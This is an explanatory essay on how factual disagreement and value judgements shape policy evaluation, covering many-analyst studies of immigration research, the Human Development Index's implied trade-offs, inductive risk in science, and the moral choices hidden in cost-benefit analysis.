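Social scientists have measured factual disagreement by giving many researchers the same data. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. In it, 161 researchers in 73 teams used a survey covering 31 countries to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care. To limit the usual incentives for bias, the organisers promised every participant co-authorship whatever the results, and asked the teams to submit a plan before running their models.

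The 71 teams that produced numerical results reported 1,253 estimates. A little over half did not differ significantly from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17 percent were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in all. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and said in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues found that the 107 decisions they could compare across teams explained less than a quarter of the variation. The researchers' expertise, their attitudes to immigration and their prior belief in the hypothesis had no significant association with the results.

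Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thought that these figures made social science look worse than it is. The teams were testing several hypotheses, because they could choose among at least two measures of immigration and six kinds of policy. Most estimates were close to zero, in line with the published study that the teams had first reproduced. Much of the variation was also between models from the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they wanted to imitate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that might be suitable for testing it. They were not trying to replicate the published study or find the best test of the hypothesis. Engzell is right that the teams did not all answer the same question, but a minister who asks whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state is being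 just as imprecise.

A broader exercise found more agreement. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five independent analysts re-examined one claim from each of 100 published studies. Of the reanalyses, 34 percent closely matched the original result, but 74 percent reached the same conclusion. Another 24 percent found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2 percent found the opposite. Experts with the same data therefore seem to disagree often about whether an effect exists and how large it is, but rarely about its direction.

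A single paper may not show readers how much its results depend on the analyst. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to rerun the analyses in ten published papers in many different ways. In five of the papers, an explicit statement about an analytical choice did not hold up on the paper's own data. In one of these, every headline result lost statistical significance when the margin of error was calculated differently, although the paper had reported that this change left its results unchanged.

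### Whether politics predicts what experts find

One of the organisers of the immigration experiment later reanalysed its data with the economist George Borjas and reached a different conclusion about the role of politics. Before the original analysis began, the participants had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) compared the 31 teams that favoured immigration with the 9 that opposed it and the moderates in between.

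The raw averages hardly differed. On a standardised scale, the estimated effect of immigration on support for social programmes was 0.014 for teams in favour of immigration and −0.019 for teams against it. After adjusting for academic discipline, skill, experience and team size, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap at 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031, which is equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates. Five design choices, such as whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by yearly arrivals, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. They argued that Breznau's earlier analysis had missed the gap because it held those choices constant, when ideology affects the results through them.

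Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but rejected their conclusion. The way Borjas and Breznau had coded disciplines effectively removed four teams whose 80 estimates contradicted the ideology hypothesis. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, this happened because the analysis compared teams within categories, and each of the four was the only team in its category. When Auspurg and Brüderl put the four teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. They called the coding an error. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that there was no such error and that their conclusions needed no correction.

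Borjas and Breznau found an effect of ideology in 88 percent of 883 models, by a lenient standard of significance. Auspurg and Brüderl found none in 81 of their 84 models. Whether ideology appears to affect the results therefore depends on how analysts choose to test for it. The experiment is much better evidence that competent people reach different results for reasons nobody has identified than that politics shapes their findings. The evidence about politics is weak because the raw gap is so small and only nine teams opposed immigration.

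Published economics also provides evidence of a link with politics. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, matched members of the American Economic Association to campaign donation records and 35 petitions. They trained a program to predict these economists' politics from phrases in their academic articles, and used it to estimate the politics of the rest. Economists whose writing looked left-wing tended to report estimates that favour government intervention, and those whose writing looked right-wing tended to report the reverse.

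One of these estimates measures how much taxable income the rich stop reporting when their tax rate rises. The larger the response, the lower the optimal top rate. Using the most right-wing author's estimate instead of the most left-wing author's lowers that rate from 77 percent to 60 percent. Both figures rest on the same assumption about how much an extra pound for the rich is worth, so two ministers who shared that assumption could still differ by 17 points because they had read different economists. Jelveh and colleagues do not claim to have shown that politics causes the difference. An economist might equally have moved to the right after finding that high taxes do a lot of damage.

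Randomised experiments can separate these explanations, but the existing ones test how experts judge research, not how they produce it. Borjas and Breznau describe an old experiment in which psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts that differed only in their conclusion. One found that student activists who had occupied a campus building had higher well-being than other students, and the other found that they had lower well-being. Left-leaning psychologists rated the manuscript more highly when it favoured the activists. Researchers in Norway likewise rated the same research design more highly when its conclusion suited the liberal left. In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) showed statements to 2,425 economists in 19 countries and randomly varied the name attached to each. The economists agreed less with the same statement when it was attributed to an economist outside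 the mainstream. That may partly be deference to reputation, which can be sensible when evidence is hard to check.

### How much disagreement would survive shared beliefs

In a 1998 survey, Victor Fuchs and colleagues asked labour and public finance economists at forty leading American universities for their estimates of economic parameters, their positions on policies and their values. About half responded. According to Jelveh and colleagues, Fuchs's team considered the strong correlation between the economists' policy positions and their values one of its most important results. If the economists had been divided only by their factual beliefs, their values should have predicted little about their policy positions.

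The correlation has two possible sources. Values may affect policy positions directly, as they do for the evaluators choosing between B and C. They may also distort beliefs about the facts, which then affect the positions. An unbiased reasoner would be free of this distortion, and Basl and Coons (2017), in *Ought to Is*, try to explain what is wrong with it. They imagine a student convinced that maximising total welfare is never wrong and that killing an innocent child always is. He concludes that killing an innocent child never maximises welfare. His argument is valid, but its conclusion seems absurd.

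An argument about tax can have the same form. Someone might believe that adopting the policy with the highest total income is never wrong and that taking income from the rich to give to the poor is always wrong, and infer that redistribution never produces the highest total. Basl and Coons reply with a dilemma. If the believer holds both principles whatever the facts are, the principles imply that redistribution could not possibly raise the total, which is plainly untrue, so the believer must give up one of them. If the believer holds them only because of how the facts seem to be, the argument either has a false premise or assumes what it is supposed to prove.

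Removing this kind of error would narrow factual disagreements without changing anyone's values. The 1998 survey gives no figure for how much political disagreement would remain, and no single figure could be right for every issue, because correcting a factual error can either end a disagreement or create one. The evaluators choosing between B and C disagree when B has a 75 percent chance of working. If they learned that the real chance was 10 percent, both would choose C despite their different values. If both had started out believing the chance was 10 percent, they would have agreed on C, and learning that it was really 75 percent would have divided them.

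## How values enter the description of a society and the handling of evidence

The two evaluators who chose between policies B and C accepted the same figures and disagreed only about what mattered. Their case suggests that an evaluation has a factual part, which unbiased reasoners can agree on, and a moral part, on which they may differ. Many philosophers doubt that anyone can keep the factual part free of values. Evaluators have to choose the words of a description, decide what to measure, and judge when the evidence is strong enough to report something as a fact. If any of these choices needs a moral premise, values affect an evaluation well before evaluators recommend a policy.

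### Words that describe and evaluate at once

The philosopher Bernard Williams called words "thick" if they both describe and evaluate, as "courageous" and "cruel" do. By comparison, "taller" only describes and "good" mainly evaluates. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam used "cruel" to argue that description and evaluation can be impossible to separate. A historian might write that a king was exceptionally cruel and that his cruelty provoked several rebellions. The historian would be explaining the rebellions, as a factual claim would, and also condemning the king.

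R. M. Hare thought that one could split a word like "cruel" into a plain description, such as "causing deep suffering", and an attitude of disapproval. Putnam replied that the plain description picks out the wrong cases. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without being cruel. Someone who deliberately corrupts a gifted young person so that the talent goes to waste is cruel, even if the victim feels no pain. To apply the word correctly to new cases, people have to understand what is bad about cruelty. Putnam accepted that distinguishing facts from values is often useful, but denied that every claim must be one or the other.

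Those who want to keep facts and values apart can drop the word "cruel", without finding a neutral synonym for it, and report what the surgeon did, how much it hurt and why he did it. This works especially well for "poverty", because a statistician can replace the word with "income below a stated line". The table applies three such lines to the four policies.

| Poverty line | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
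| £11,000 a year | One third poor | None | None | None |
| £15,000 a year | One third poor | None | One third poor | None |
| 60 percent of the middle group's income | One third poor | One third poor | One third poor | One third poor |

An official could use the same income data to truthfully report that policy C abolishes poverty or that it leaves the poverty rate unchanged, depending on where the official draws the poverty line. After choosing a line, the official only has to count the people below it. But to defend that line as the right measure of poverty, the official needs a view about what kind of life is unacceptable.

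Philippe Mongin's *Value Judgments and Value Neutrality in Economics* (2006) illustrates this with an imaginary dispute. A development economist says that people who have enough food, basic education and health care are not poor. A critic answers that they are still poor if they can afford nothing more. The two may know the same facts about how these people live. They disagree about whether it is poverty because they disagree about how bad such a life is.

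Mongin argues that "poverty" describes and evaluates at the same time, and would lose its factual meaning without the evaluative one. He rejects the view that the word is merely ambiguous, with the economist using it for a measurement and the critic for a complaint, because an ambiguous word has only one meaning at a time.

Mongin seems right about how people use the word, but an unbiased reasoner could avoid it and report the incomes instead. "Cruel" is harder to avoid. If Putnam is right, a reasoner with only neutral words could describe a prison in full detail and still be unable to report whether it is cruel. A reasoner who does call it cruel has already evaluated it, and so has not reached that conclusion from neutral facts alone.

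### Four positions on neutrality in economics

Economists have argued for a century about whether their work should be free of value judgements. Mongin distinguishes four positions:

- **Strong neutrality:** economists should make no value judgements in their professional work. Lionel Robbins took this view in 1932.
- **Weak neutrality:** economists may make some value judgements, because these are few, easy to recognise and separable from their factual claims.
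- **Strong non-neutrality:** value judgements run through everything economists do. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal argued that a disinterested social science is logically impossible.
- **Weak non-neutrality:** economists rightly make many value judgements, some of them hard to spot or to separate from factual claims, but other economic statements are purely factual. This is Mongin's own position.

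Mongin argues against Myrdal that economists can report some facts, such as tons of cement, numbers of supermarkets and income tax rates, without evaluating anything. Myrdal also argued that researchers' interests guide what they study. Mongin replies that an economist can investigate income inequality in France without thinking it good or bad. Finding a subject interesting is a kind of value judgement, but a harmless one.

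Mongin proposes a two-stage test to identify the judgements that do matter. The first stage is to ask whether a statement contains an evaluative predicate, a term that appraises what it is applied to. "The more equal the income distribution, the more just it is" contains one. "In most countries income is less unequal than wealth, as measured by the Gini coefficient" does not, because the Gini coefficient is a formula for how unevenly people share something. Mongin expects nearly all economists to agree about these two statements but to disagree about "People with less than $5 a day are living in a state of poverty".

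The second stage is to ask whether the speaker sincerely asserts the statement. An economist who writes that Margaret Thatcher believed active trade unions were bad for the economy uses the evaluative word "bad", but the judgement is Thatcher's. Mongin also imagines Alan Greenspan, as head of the US central bank, announcing that higher interest rates would have the bad consequence of slowing the recovery. If he privately welcomed a slower recovery and said this only to convince the markets that he would not raise rates, he would have made an evaluative statement but no value judgement.

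Mongin does not present the test as mechanical. Philosophers do not agree on what makes a predicate evaluative, and readers of Greenspan's press release may be unable to tell what he thinks. Whether "efficient" passes the first stage depends on what the speaker means. In one technical sense, a policy is efficient if no available alternative would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Judged by income, B, C and D are all efficient in this sense when compared with one another and with A, so a minister who calls C "the efficient policy" is probably recommending it.

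An evaluator who tries to stay neutral by only reporting other people's values may still have to choose among them. The sociologist Max Weber thought that a social scientist could reconstruct the values of a typical trade unionist without endorsing them. Mongin points out that the unionist's stated values may conflict or leave gaps. Logic can show that two values are inconsistent but not which one to drop, and he suspects that scholars often keep the values they hold themselves. An unbiased reasoner who knew what each citizen thought could report all of it, including the conflicts, but to say what "the public" values, the reasoner would have to decide which inconsistent opinions to discard.

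### Ranking whole societies

Choosing to study income inequality need not commit anyone to a view about it, but combining several measurements into one ranking requires deciding how much each one matters. In an example from *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023), Jack dribbles better than Nashid but shoots worse. Saying who is the more skilled basketball player overall means weighing dribbling against shooting, and many philosophers, though not all, think that no weighting is uniquely correct. A purpose can sometimes supply the weights, as when a coach needs someone to take free throws or a government wants only to reduce infant deaths. The question "Which country is doing better?" specifies no such purpose.

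The best-known attempt to answer that question in one number is the Human Development Index (HDI), published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person on a scale from 0 to 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) states that the world's HDI rose by 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years.

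UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out the calculation. Here L is life expectancy in years and Y is yearly income per person in dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries:

Health index = (L − 20) / (85 − 20)

Education index = average of (expected years of schooling / 18) and (mean years of schooling / 15)

Income index = (ln Y − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100)

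HDI = (health index × education index × income index)^(1/3)

Expected years of schooling are the years a child starting school can expect to receive, and mean years are the average that adults have completed. The logarithm, ln, makes each extra dollar count for less as income rises. Benin has a life expectancy of 60.8 years, which gives a health index of 40.8 / 65 = 0.628. Its education index is 0.396 and its income index is 0.550, so its HDI is the cube root of 0.628 × 0.396 × 0.550, or 0.515.

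The cube root of a product is called the geometric mean. Until 2010, UNDP used the ordinary average of the three indices instead. The choice matters because a country with one very low index does worse under the geometric mean. In the 2023 figures in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025), the Democratic Republic of Congo scores 0.522 and Djibouti 0.513. People in Djibouti live longer and have over four times the income, but they have much less schooling. With the same figures, the ordinary average would give Djibouti about 0.547 and Congo 0.532, reversing their order.

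### What the index pays for a year of life

A formula that combines income with life expectancy also implies a price for a year of life. Suppose that life expectancy falls slightly, and ask how much income would have to rise to keep the HDI the same. Because the formula multiplies the indices, a 1 percent fall in one cancels a 1 percent rise in another. Near a country's present position, losing a year of life lowers the health index by a fraction 1 / (L − 20), and gaining a dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1 / (Y × ln(Y/100)). Dividing the first fraction by the second gives the price:

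Price of a year of life = Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

The table applies this to UNDP's figures for 2023. The price is in extra yearly income per person.

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Implied price of a year of life | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | $688 | 57.6 | $35 | 5% |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $339 | 9% |
| India | $9,047 | 72.0 | $784 | 9% |
| United Kingdom | $54,372 | 81.3 | $5,587 | 10% |
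| United States | $73,650 | 79.3 | $8,200 | 11% |

Income per person in the United States is about 107 times that in South Sudan, but the implied price of a year of life is more than 230 times as high. With the ordinary average, the price would be about 10 percent of income everywhere, or $70 in South Sudan. Norway's income per person is above the $75,000 ceiling, so extra income can't raise its HDI or offset the loss of a year of life in the index.

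Martin Ravallion, then a research director at the World Bank, drew attention to these prices soon after UNDP changed the formula. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) reported a price of 51 cents in Zimbabwe, compared with about $9,000 in the richest countries. If a policy had raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents a year and shortened lives by a year, the country's "human development" would have gone up. The price was so low because Zimbabwe's income was barely above the formula's minimum, which UNDP later reduced. Ravallion did not claim to know the right price, but he was puzzled that reports meant to promote health used one that seemed so low for poor countries.

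By contrast, Ravallion (2012) found in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the index valued an extra year of schooling at many times its economic return. Under the current formula, Benin's HDI would stay the same if adults averaged one more year of schooling and life expectancy fell by just over three years.

Francisco Rodríguez, head of research for UNDP's report, thought these calculations misread the index. In *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010), he argued that the HDI measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, and that societies may also value other things. A year of life has a high price in rich countries because extra income adds little to capabilities there, so nobody should read that price as the value of a life. He defended the geometric mean by arguing that improvements should count for more where people have less.

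Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent. If trade-offs between health and income did not matter, UNDP would have had no reason to replace a formula because its trade-offs were too rigid. He thought anyone using an index that combines several things was entitled to know how much of one it treats as equal in value to a given amount of another.

Rodríguez has a point about the dollar figures. If a dollar does more for a person in South Sudan than for one in the United States, fewer dollars should offset the same loss, and how much a dollar does is partly a factual question. But the facts do not determine the exact rate of exchange, which depends on UNDP's decisions to use a logarithm, multiply the three indices and weight them equally. No survey could show that a year of schooling in Benin expands people's capabilities as much as three years of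 life unless somebody first decided which capabilities matter and how much.

*The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the alternative index Ravallion preferred has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. It then shows how to build an index without either fault. To judge whether the new index is sensible, however, readers need to already have some idea of which countries are doing well.

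The choice of what to include can matter even more than the weights. The HDI uses average income, so it could not distinguish policy A from policy D, which have the same total. UNDP publishes another version that reduces a country's score for inequality, which lowers Nepal's from 0.622 to 0.437. A third version, UNDP's *Planetary pressures–adjusted Human Development Index* (2025), accounts for carbon emissions and material use. Kuwait falls 82 places in it and Georgia rises 32.

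In December 2026, UNDP added an index of how well people and nature thrive together. *The Nature Relationship Index* (2026) reports an average score of 0.62 for the countries with the lowest human development and 0.61 for those with the highest. UNDP says the index can inform choices but does not prescribe them, which is a reasonable way to use all these indices. Someone who wants to know which countries to imitate must still decide which index to follow.

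### How much evidence is enough

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements as part of their job, even when they choose neutral words and measure only one thing. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

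We can state the argument as a formula. Suppose that an analyst has to report whether policy B would drive investment abroad, and puts the probability at p. A false alarm would be to report that it would when it would not, and a miss would be to report that it would not when it would. Reporting the danger has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Denying it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. The analyst does better to report the danger whenever p is above the threshold p*:

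p* = cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 percent. If they are equally bad, it is 50 percent. In the version of policy B with a 25 percent chance of driving investment abroad, an analyst using the first threshold would report that it will, and an analyst using the second would report that it won't, even though both have the same evidence and the same probability.

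To compare a false alarm with a miss, the analyst must decide how much losses to the poor matter compared with losses to everyone else, because the amounts of money alone are not enough. If the government drops B after a false alarm and stays with A, each person in the poorest group misses out on an extra £8,000 a year. If it adopts B after a miss, the poorest have the same £10,000 as under A, but each person in the middle group loses £4,000 and each of the richest loses £20,000.

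Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, answered in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. A doctor who vaccinates children and a vet who vaccinates monkeys may need different levels of certainty that the same batch of vaccine is safe, so no single verdict from the laboratory would suit both. An analyst who followed Jeffrey's advice would tell the minister only that there is a 25 percent chance of driving investment abroad.

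Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 25 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 25 percent. This is not very convincing against Jeffrey, for whom a probability is a degree of belief. Someone can be 25 percent confident of something without accepting a hypothesis about its probability.

Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, raised a more practical difficulty in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists have to make uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical, and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer makes overly strict regulation more likely, and counting them as harmless makes overly lax regulation more likely.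 The teams that analysed the immigration survey also made many such choices before they had any estimates.

Douglas thinks values may help scientists decide how much evidence is enough, but must never take the place of evidence. For example, a toxicologist may demand stronger evidence that a chemical is safe when a mistake could kill people, but may not treat the popularity of a ban as evidence that the chemical is dangerous.

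The German philosopher Gregor Betz replied in 2013 with *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal*, the ideal that scientists should not let moral or political values affect how they justify their findings. Betz argued that scientists can avoid Douglas's problem by hedging. When it is doubtful whether a slide shows cancer, they can report that experts disagree and give the range of results that follows from each reading. He held that they can keep weakening a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, as certain as the things everybody relies on in daily life, and that they then no longer have to consider the consequences of error.

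A hedged claim can be too broad to help a minister who has to decide within days, so advisers have to choose between more certainty and more information. Katie Steele argued in 2012 that advisers also make value judgements when they have to express their beliefs on a standard scale, with terms such as "likely" or "very likely", because they may have to round up or down. These objections show that real advisers will find Betz's method hard to follow, but not that values must enter for someone with enough time and a precise enough language.

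Some recent defenders of the ideal give moral reasons for it. Liam Kofi Bright (2018) revived an argument by the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois that scientists should pursue only the truth in their research, because a democracy needs science that the public can trust. Many other philosophers assume that values influence science and ask which influences are legitimate, a question that Bennett Holman and Torsten Wilholt (2022) call "the new demarcation problem". S. Andrew Schroeder has proposed that scientists who must make value judgements should generally use the public's values instead of their own. That might make their advice more democratic, but it would still depend on moral premises.

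### What unlimited knowledge would remove

Rudner's problem does not arise for a reasoner who knows every relevant fact. Such a reasoner gives the claim that B would drive investment abroad a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, so whether they accept it does not depend on where the threshold is set, provided both mistakes count as bad to some degree. They would also have no doubts about a slide, except about what the word "cancer" should cover. As evidence improves, fewer conclusions depend on how bad each mistake would be.

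Knowing more does not help in the same way with choosing what to describe. A reasoner with a complete record of Djibouti and Congo would still have to weigh longer lives against more schooling before saying which country was doing better. Reciting the whole record would avoid that choice, but it would not rank the countries.

Even "every relevant fact" presupposes a standard of relevance. Phillips-Brown makes a similar point about search engines. A detailed page about how hurricanes form and a short page about Hurricane Katrina are relevant to the query "hurricane" in different ways, and the aim of showing relevant pages does not determine which should come first. For policy, the income table is enough for someone who cares only about total income or only about the poorest group. Someone who believes in strong property rights would also want to know how the richest group came by its £100,000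 a year, which the table does not show.

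## Whose interests count and what they are worth in money

Many governments use cost-benefit analysis to turn facts like those in the income table into a recommendation. Analysts put money values on a policy's effects and compare total gains with total losses. *The Politics of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Mouter, 2019) reports that nearly all Western countries require such an analysis before they fund a large transport project. American agencies also use the method for environmental, health and safety rules. Before analysts can add anything up, they must decide whose gains and losses to include and what each is worth. These choices are easy to overlook because the result is a single sum of money, which may seem to be a verdict that any unbiased reasoner would have to accept.

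### Who has standing

People have standing in an evaluation if their gains and losses enter the total. Analysts usually count everyone in a country who has some rights of citizenship, and leave out people who live abroad. This choice can change the result even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose the richest group in the example were foreign owners living abroad, or the poorest were migrant workers without citizenship. The table adds up the income, in thousands of pounds, of one person from each group that counts.

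| Who counts | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | 150 | 144 | 155 | 150 |
| Everyone except the richest | 50 | 58 | 54 | 60 |
| Everyone except the poorest | 140 | 126 | 143 | 134 |

When everyone is counted, C has the highest total, and A and D are equal. D has the highest total if the richest are not counted, but a lower total than A if the poorest are not counted.

A reasoner could know where all these people live, what taxes they pay and how much they can suffer, and still not know which of those facts makes a person's interests count. Cosmopolitans, who think that national borders make no moral difference, want governments to count foreigners and residents equally. Their opponents hold that a government answers only to its own citizens. Mouter concludes that no further research could settle this disagreement. According to two legal scholars he cites, American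 institutions have valued foreign lives at anything from nothing to the same as American lives, without explaining why.

As a compromise, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein propose counting foreigners to the extent that Americans care about them, as measured by what Americans would pay to help them. That amount is an empirical question, but using it to set policy still requires a moral premise. If an American dam flooded a village abroad and no American minded, the harm to the villagers would be counted as costing nothing. Someone who accepts the compromise must think that Americans would owe the villagers nothing in that case.

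Most analyses already treat animals this way. In them, a rule that frees hens from cages has a benefit only if people would pay for it, however much the hens suffer. The philosopher Peter Singer objects that equal suffering deserves equal weight whichever species feels it.

Nobody can ask future people what they would pay. If a store of nuclear waste might leak in 300 years, an analyst who counts the people who will live nearby must guess what they will want. An analyst who leaves them out can include only how much people alive today care about them. The social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide, depends heavily on whether the interests of future people and foreigners count.

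Gains from crime show that even a nearly unanimous choice about standing rests on a moral premise. Suppose a thief steals a bicycle worth £300 to its owner and £50 to the thief. The theft costs society £250 if the thief's gain counts and £300 if it doesn't. A police patrol that spends £275 for each theft it prevents is therefore worthwhile only if the thief's gain is left out. Most people would leave it out because the thief had no right to it. An analyst could avoid that judgement by leaving out every gain that the law forbids. But the law in the American South in the 1850s forbade enslaved people to escape, so this rule would have given their freedom no value.

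Analysts also have to decide which of a person's wishes count. Posner and Sunstein think an analysis of a rule against prison rape should include what Americans outside prison would pay to prevent it. Some people who believe that criminals deserve to suffer might pay to keep prisons brutal. An analyst who counts what the first group would pay but not what the second would pay has judged which wishes deserve weight.

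### What people would pay and what they would accept

Analysts usually measure a gain or loss by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. The alternative is willingness to accept, the least money a person would take to forgo the benefit or put up with the harm. Analysts infer these amounts from what people do in markets or ask about them in surveys.

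The two measures differ partly because people can pay only what they have but can demand any amount. In standard theory this matters little for small changes, but David Weimer, who studies how to value the benefits of public policies, treats unexpectedly large gaps between the two measures as one of the main problems that behavioural economics raises for the method. A common explanation for these gaps is that people mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. The economist Tyler Cowen lists the choice between the two measures among the critical issues in cost-benefit analysis.

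Suppose a factory would earn £8,000 a year by working at night. A neighbour with an income of £10,000 would pay at most £3,000 a year to stop the noise, but would not accept the noise for less than £12,000 a year. Night work passes a cost-benefit test if the analyst uses willingness to pay, and fails if the analyst uses willingness to accept. The choice of measure depends on who has which right. If the neighbour has a right to sleep, the factory should have to buy the neighbour's consent, so the analyst should use willingness to accept. If the factory has a right to make noise, the neighbour should have to buy silence, and willingness to pay is the right measure. Legal research can establish which right the law recognises, but not whether the law ought to recognise it.

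Even where the two measures agree, they do not show how much a harm matters to somebody. The Norwegian economist Karine Nyborg, in *Project Evaluation with Democratic Decision-Making*, explains why with a formula. For a small improvement in the environment,

willingness to pay = value of the improvement to the person / value of an extra pound to the person

A person who would pay little for a clearer lake may not care about lakes or may badly need the money. When analysts rank several projects for one person, the value of extra money to that person stays the same, so willingness to pay ranks the projects as that person would. When they compare two people, extra money may be worth more to one than to the other. Nyborg likens the problem to buying a computer. A shopper can compare two prices in Norwegian kroner without an exchange rate, but needs one to compare a price in kroner with a price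 in dollars.

Suppose the country is under policy A and must build a waste plant next to one of the three groups. The plant would do equal harm to whoever lived beside it, and each person would pay 5 percent of their income to avoid it.

| | Poorest group | Middle group | Richest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | £10,000 | £40,000 | £100,000 |
| Willingness to pay to avoid the plant | £500 | £2,000 | £5,000 |

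Since the groups are the same size, the harm has the lowest money value where the poorest group lives, so the method places the plant there. Nothing about the plant or its neighbours' health favours that site. Nyborg gives a similar example of a power line that must cross one of two recreation areas, which differ only in their users' incomes. The line goes through the poorer users' area. If the government later needs a site for a hazardous waste dump, the same calculation places the dump in that area too.

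A defender of the method can answer that the poorest group is the cheapest to compensate. If each of the richest paid £1,000 to someone in the poorest group, the poorest would receive more than they would have paid to avoid the plant, and the richest would spend £4,000 less than they would have paid to avoid it. Both groups might then prefer the plant to be near the poorest, assuming that the compensation people would accept is close to what they would pay to avoid the plant. But the analysis doesn't require anybody to make the payment, and without it the poorest get the plant and no compensation. Critics of the Kaldor-Hicks test also object that it requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, not that they do.

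Governments often avoid this result by using the same value for everyone. With an average value of £2,500 per person, the three sites for the waste plant would tie. The UK's Department for Transport uses one value of travel time for rich and poor because it thinks investment would otherwise go to rich areas. That reason is moral, and the department openly lets it override the evidence about what different people would pay.

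### The value of a statistical life

Analysts use the same method to put a money value on saving lives. Suppose that 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying from something in their drinking water, and that each would pay £100 to remove it. Together they would pay £10 million to prevent one expected death. This sum is the value of a statistical life:

value of a statistical life = willingness to pay / reduction in risk = £100 / (1/100,000) = £10 million

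The name has caused a lot of misunderstanding. Nobody in the example would sell their life for £10 million, and most would pay whatever they had to escape certain death. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2010) points out in *Cost–Benefit Analysis* that these values describe how much a society tends to spend, or ought to spend, to save a life. They are not prices, because nobody can buy a person or the right to kill one. The calculation supports only a version of the claim about what a society tends to spend, which is very different from a claim about what it ought to spend.

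American agencies used a figure of about $9 million in 2017, according to a study that Mouter cites. Economists usually estimate such figures from how much more people earn in dangerous jobs. Hansson describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used values from male workers' pay for fatal accident risks to assess a limit on arsenic in drinking water. It could have asked water drinkers what they would pay, or looked at sales of bottled water. To transfer a value like this, an analyst has to assume that a death at work and a death from arsenic are equally worth preventing. Some people would pay more to protect children, or people facing risks they cannot avoid, and Hansson thinks such differences may be justified.

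Richer people would usually pay more to reduce a risk, so their statistical lives have a higher value unless the analyst uses one figure for everybody. Sunstein argues that a uniform figure can harm the poor. If they would pay only $60 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk, a rule that makes them pay $100 costs more than they think it is worth. He adds that such a rule insults their dignity by overriding their choices. His argument is persuasive when poor people bear the cost themselves, for example through their water bills. When taxpayers or shareholders pay, a lower value for the poor just means they get less protection.

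Multiplying a risk by the number of people who face it also hides how the risk is spread. In the conference slides *Disinfecting Cost-Benefit Analysis of Hidden Value-Laden Constraints*, Finkel (2016) compares 200,000 people who each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying with 199 people who each have a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of deaths is 2 in the first group and 1.99 in the second, so analysts treat the first case as slightly worse. Yet each person in the smaller group faces a risk a thousand times as great, and someone who thinks nobody should have to bear such a risk would help them first. Finkel also objects that analysts value an extra 50 hours of life as highly as an extra 50 years.

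The dollar value placed on a life can decide whether a rule passes a cost-benefit test. In 2006 the US workplace safety agency cut the permitted exposure to chromium-VI, which causes lung cancer. According to Finkel, the benefits were $504 million a year, from about 90 deaths averted, and the costs were $273 million. If the deaths account for the whole benefit, each was valued at about $5.6 million. At $3 million each, the costs would have slightly exceeded the benefits.

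### EPA's decision to stop pricing health benefits

In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), EPA stopped putting money values on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, two air pollutants that damage the lungs and heart. These benefits had accounted for most or all of the money value of many earlier air pollution rules, including some aimed at other pollutants.

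In the economic analysis for the rule, EPA (2026) said its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision". It had often multiplied the tons of pollution removed by a national average benefit per ton, although the benefit depends on local weather, chemistry and population. It also argued that the effects of pollution become harder to estimate as the air gets cleaner. EPA will continue to report emissions and plans to resume putting a dollar value on their effects once it is confident in its models.

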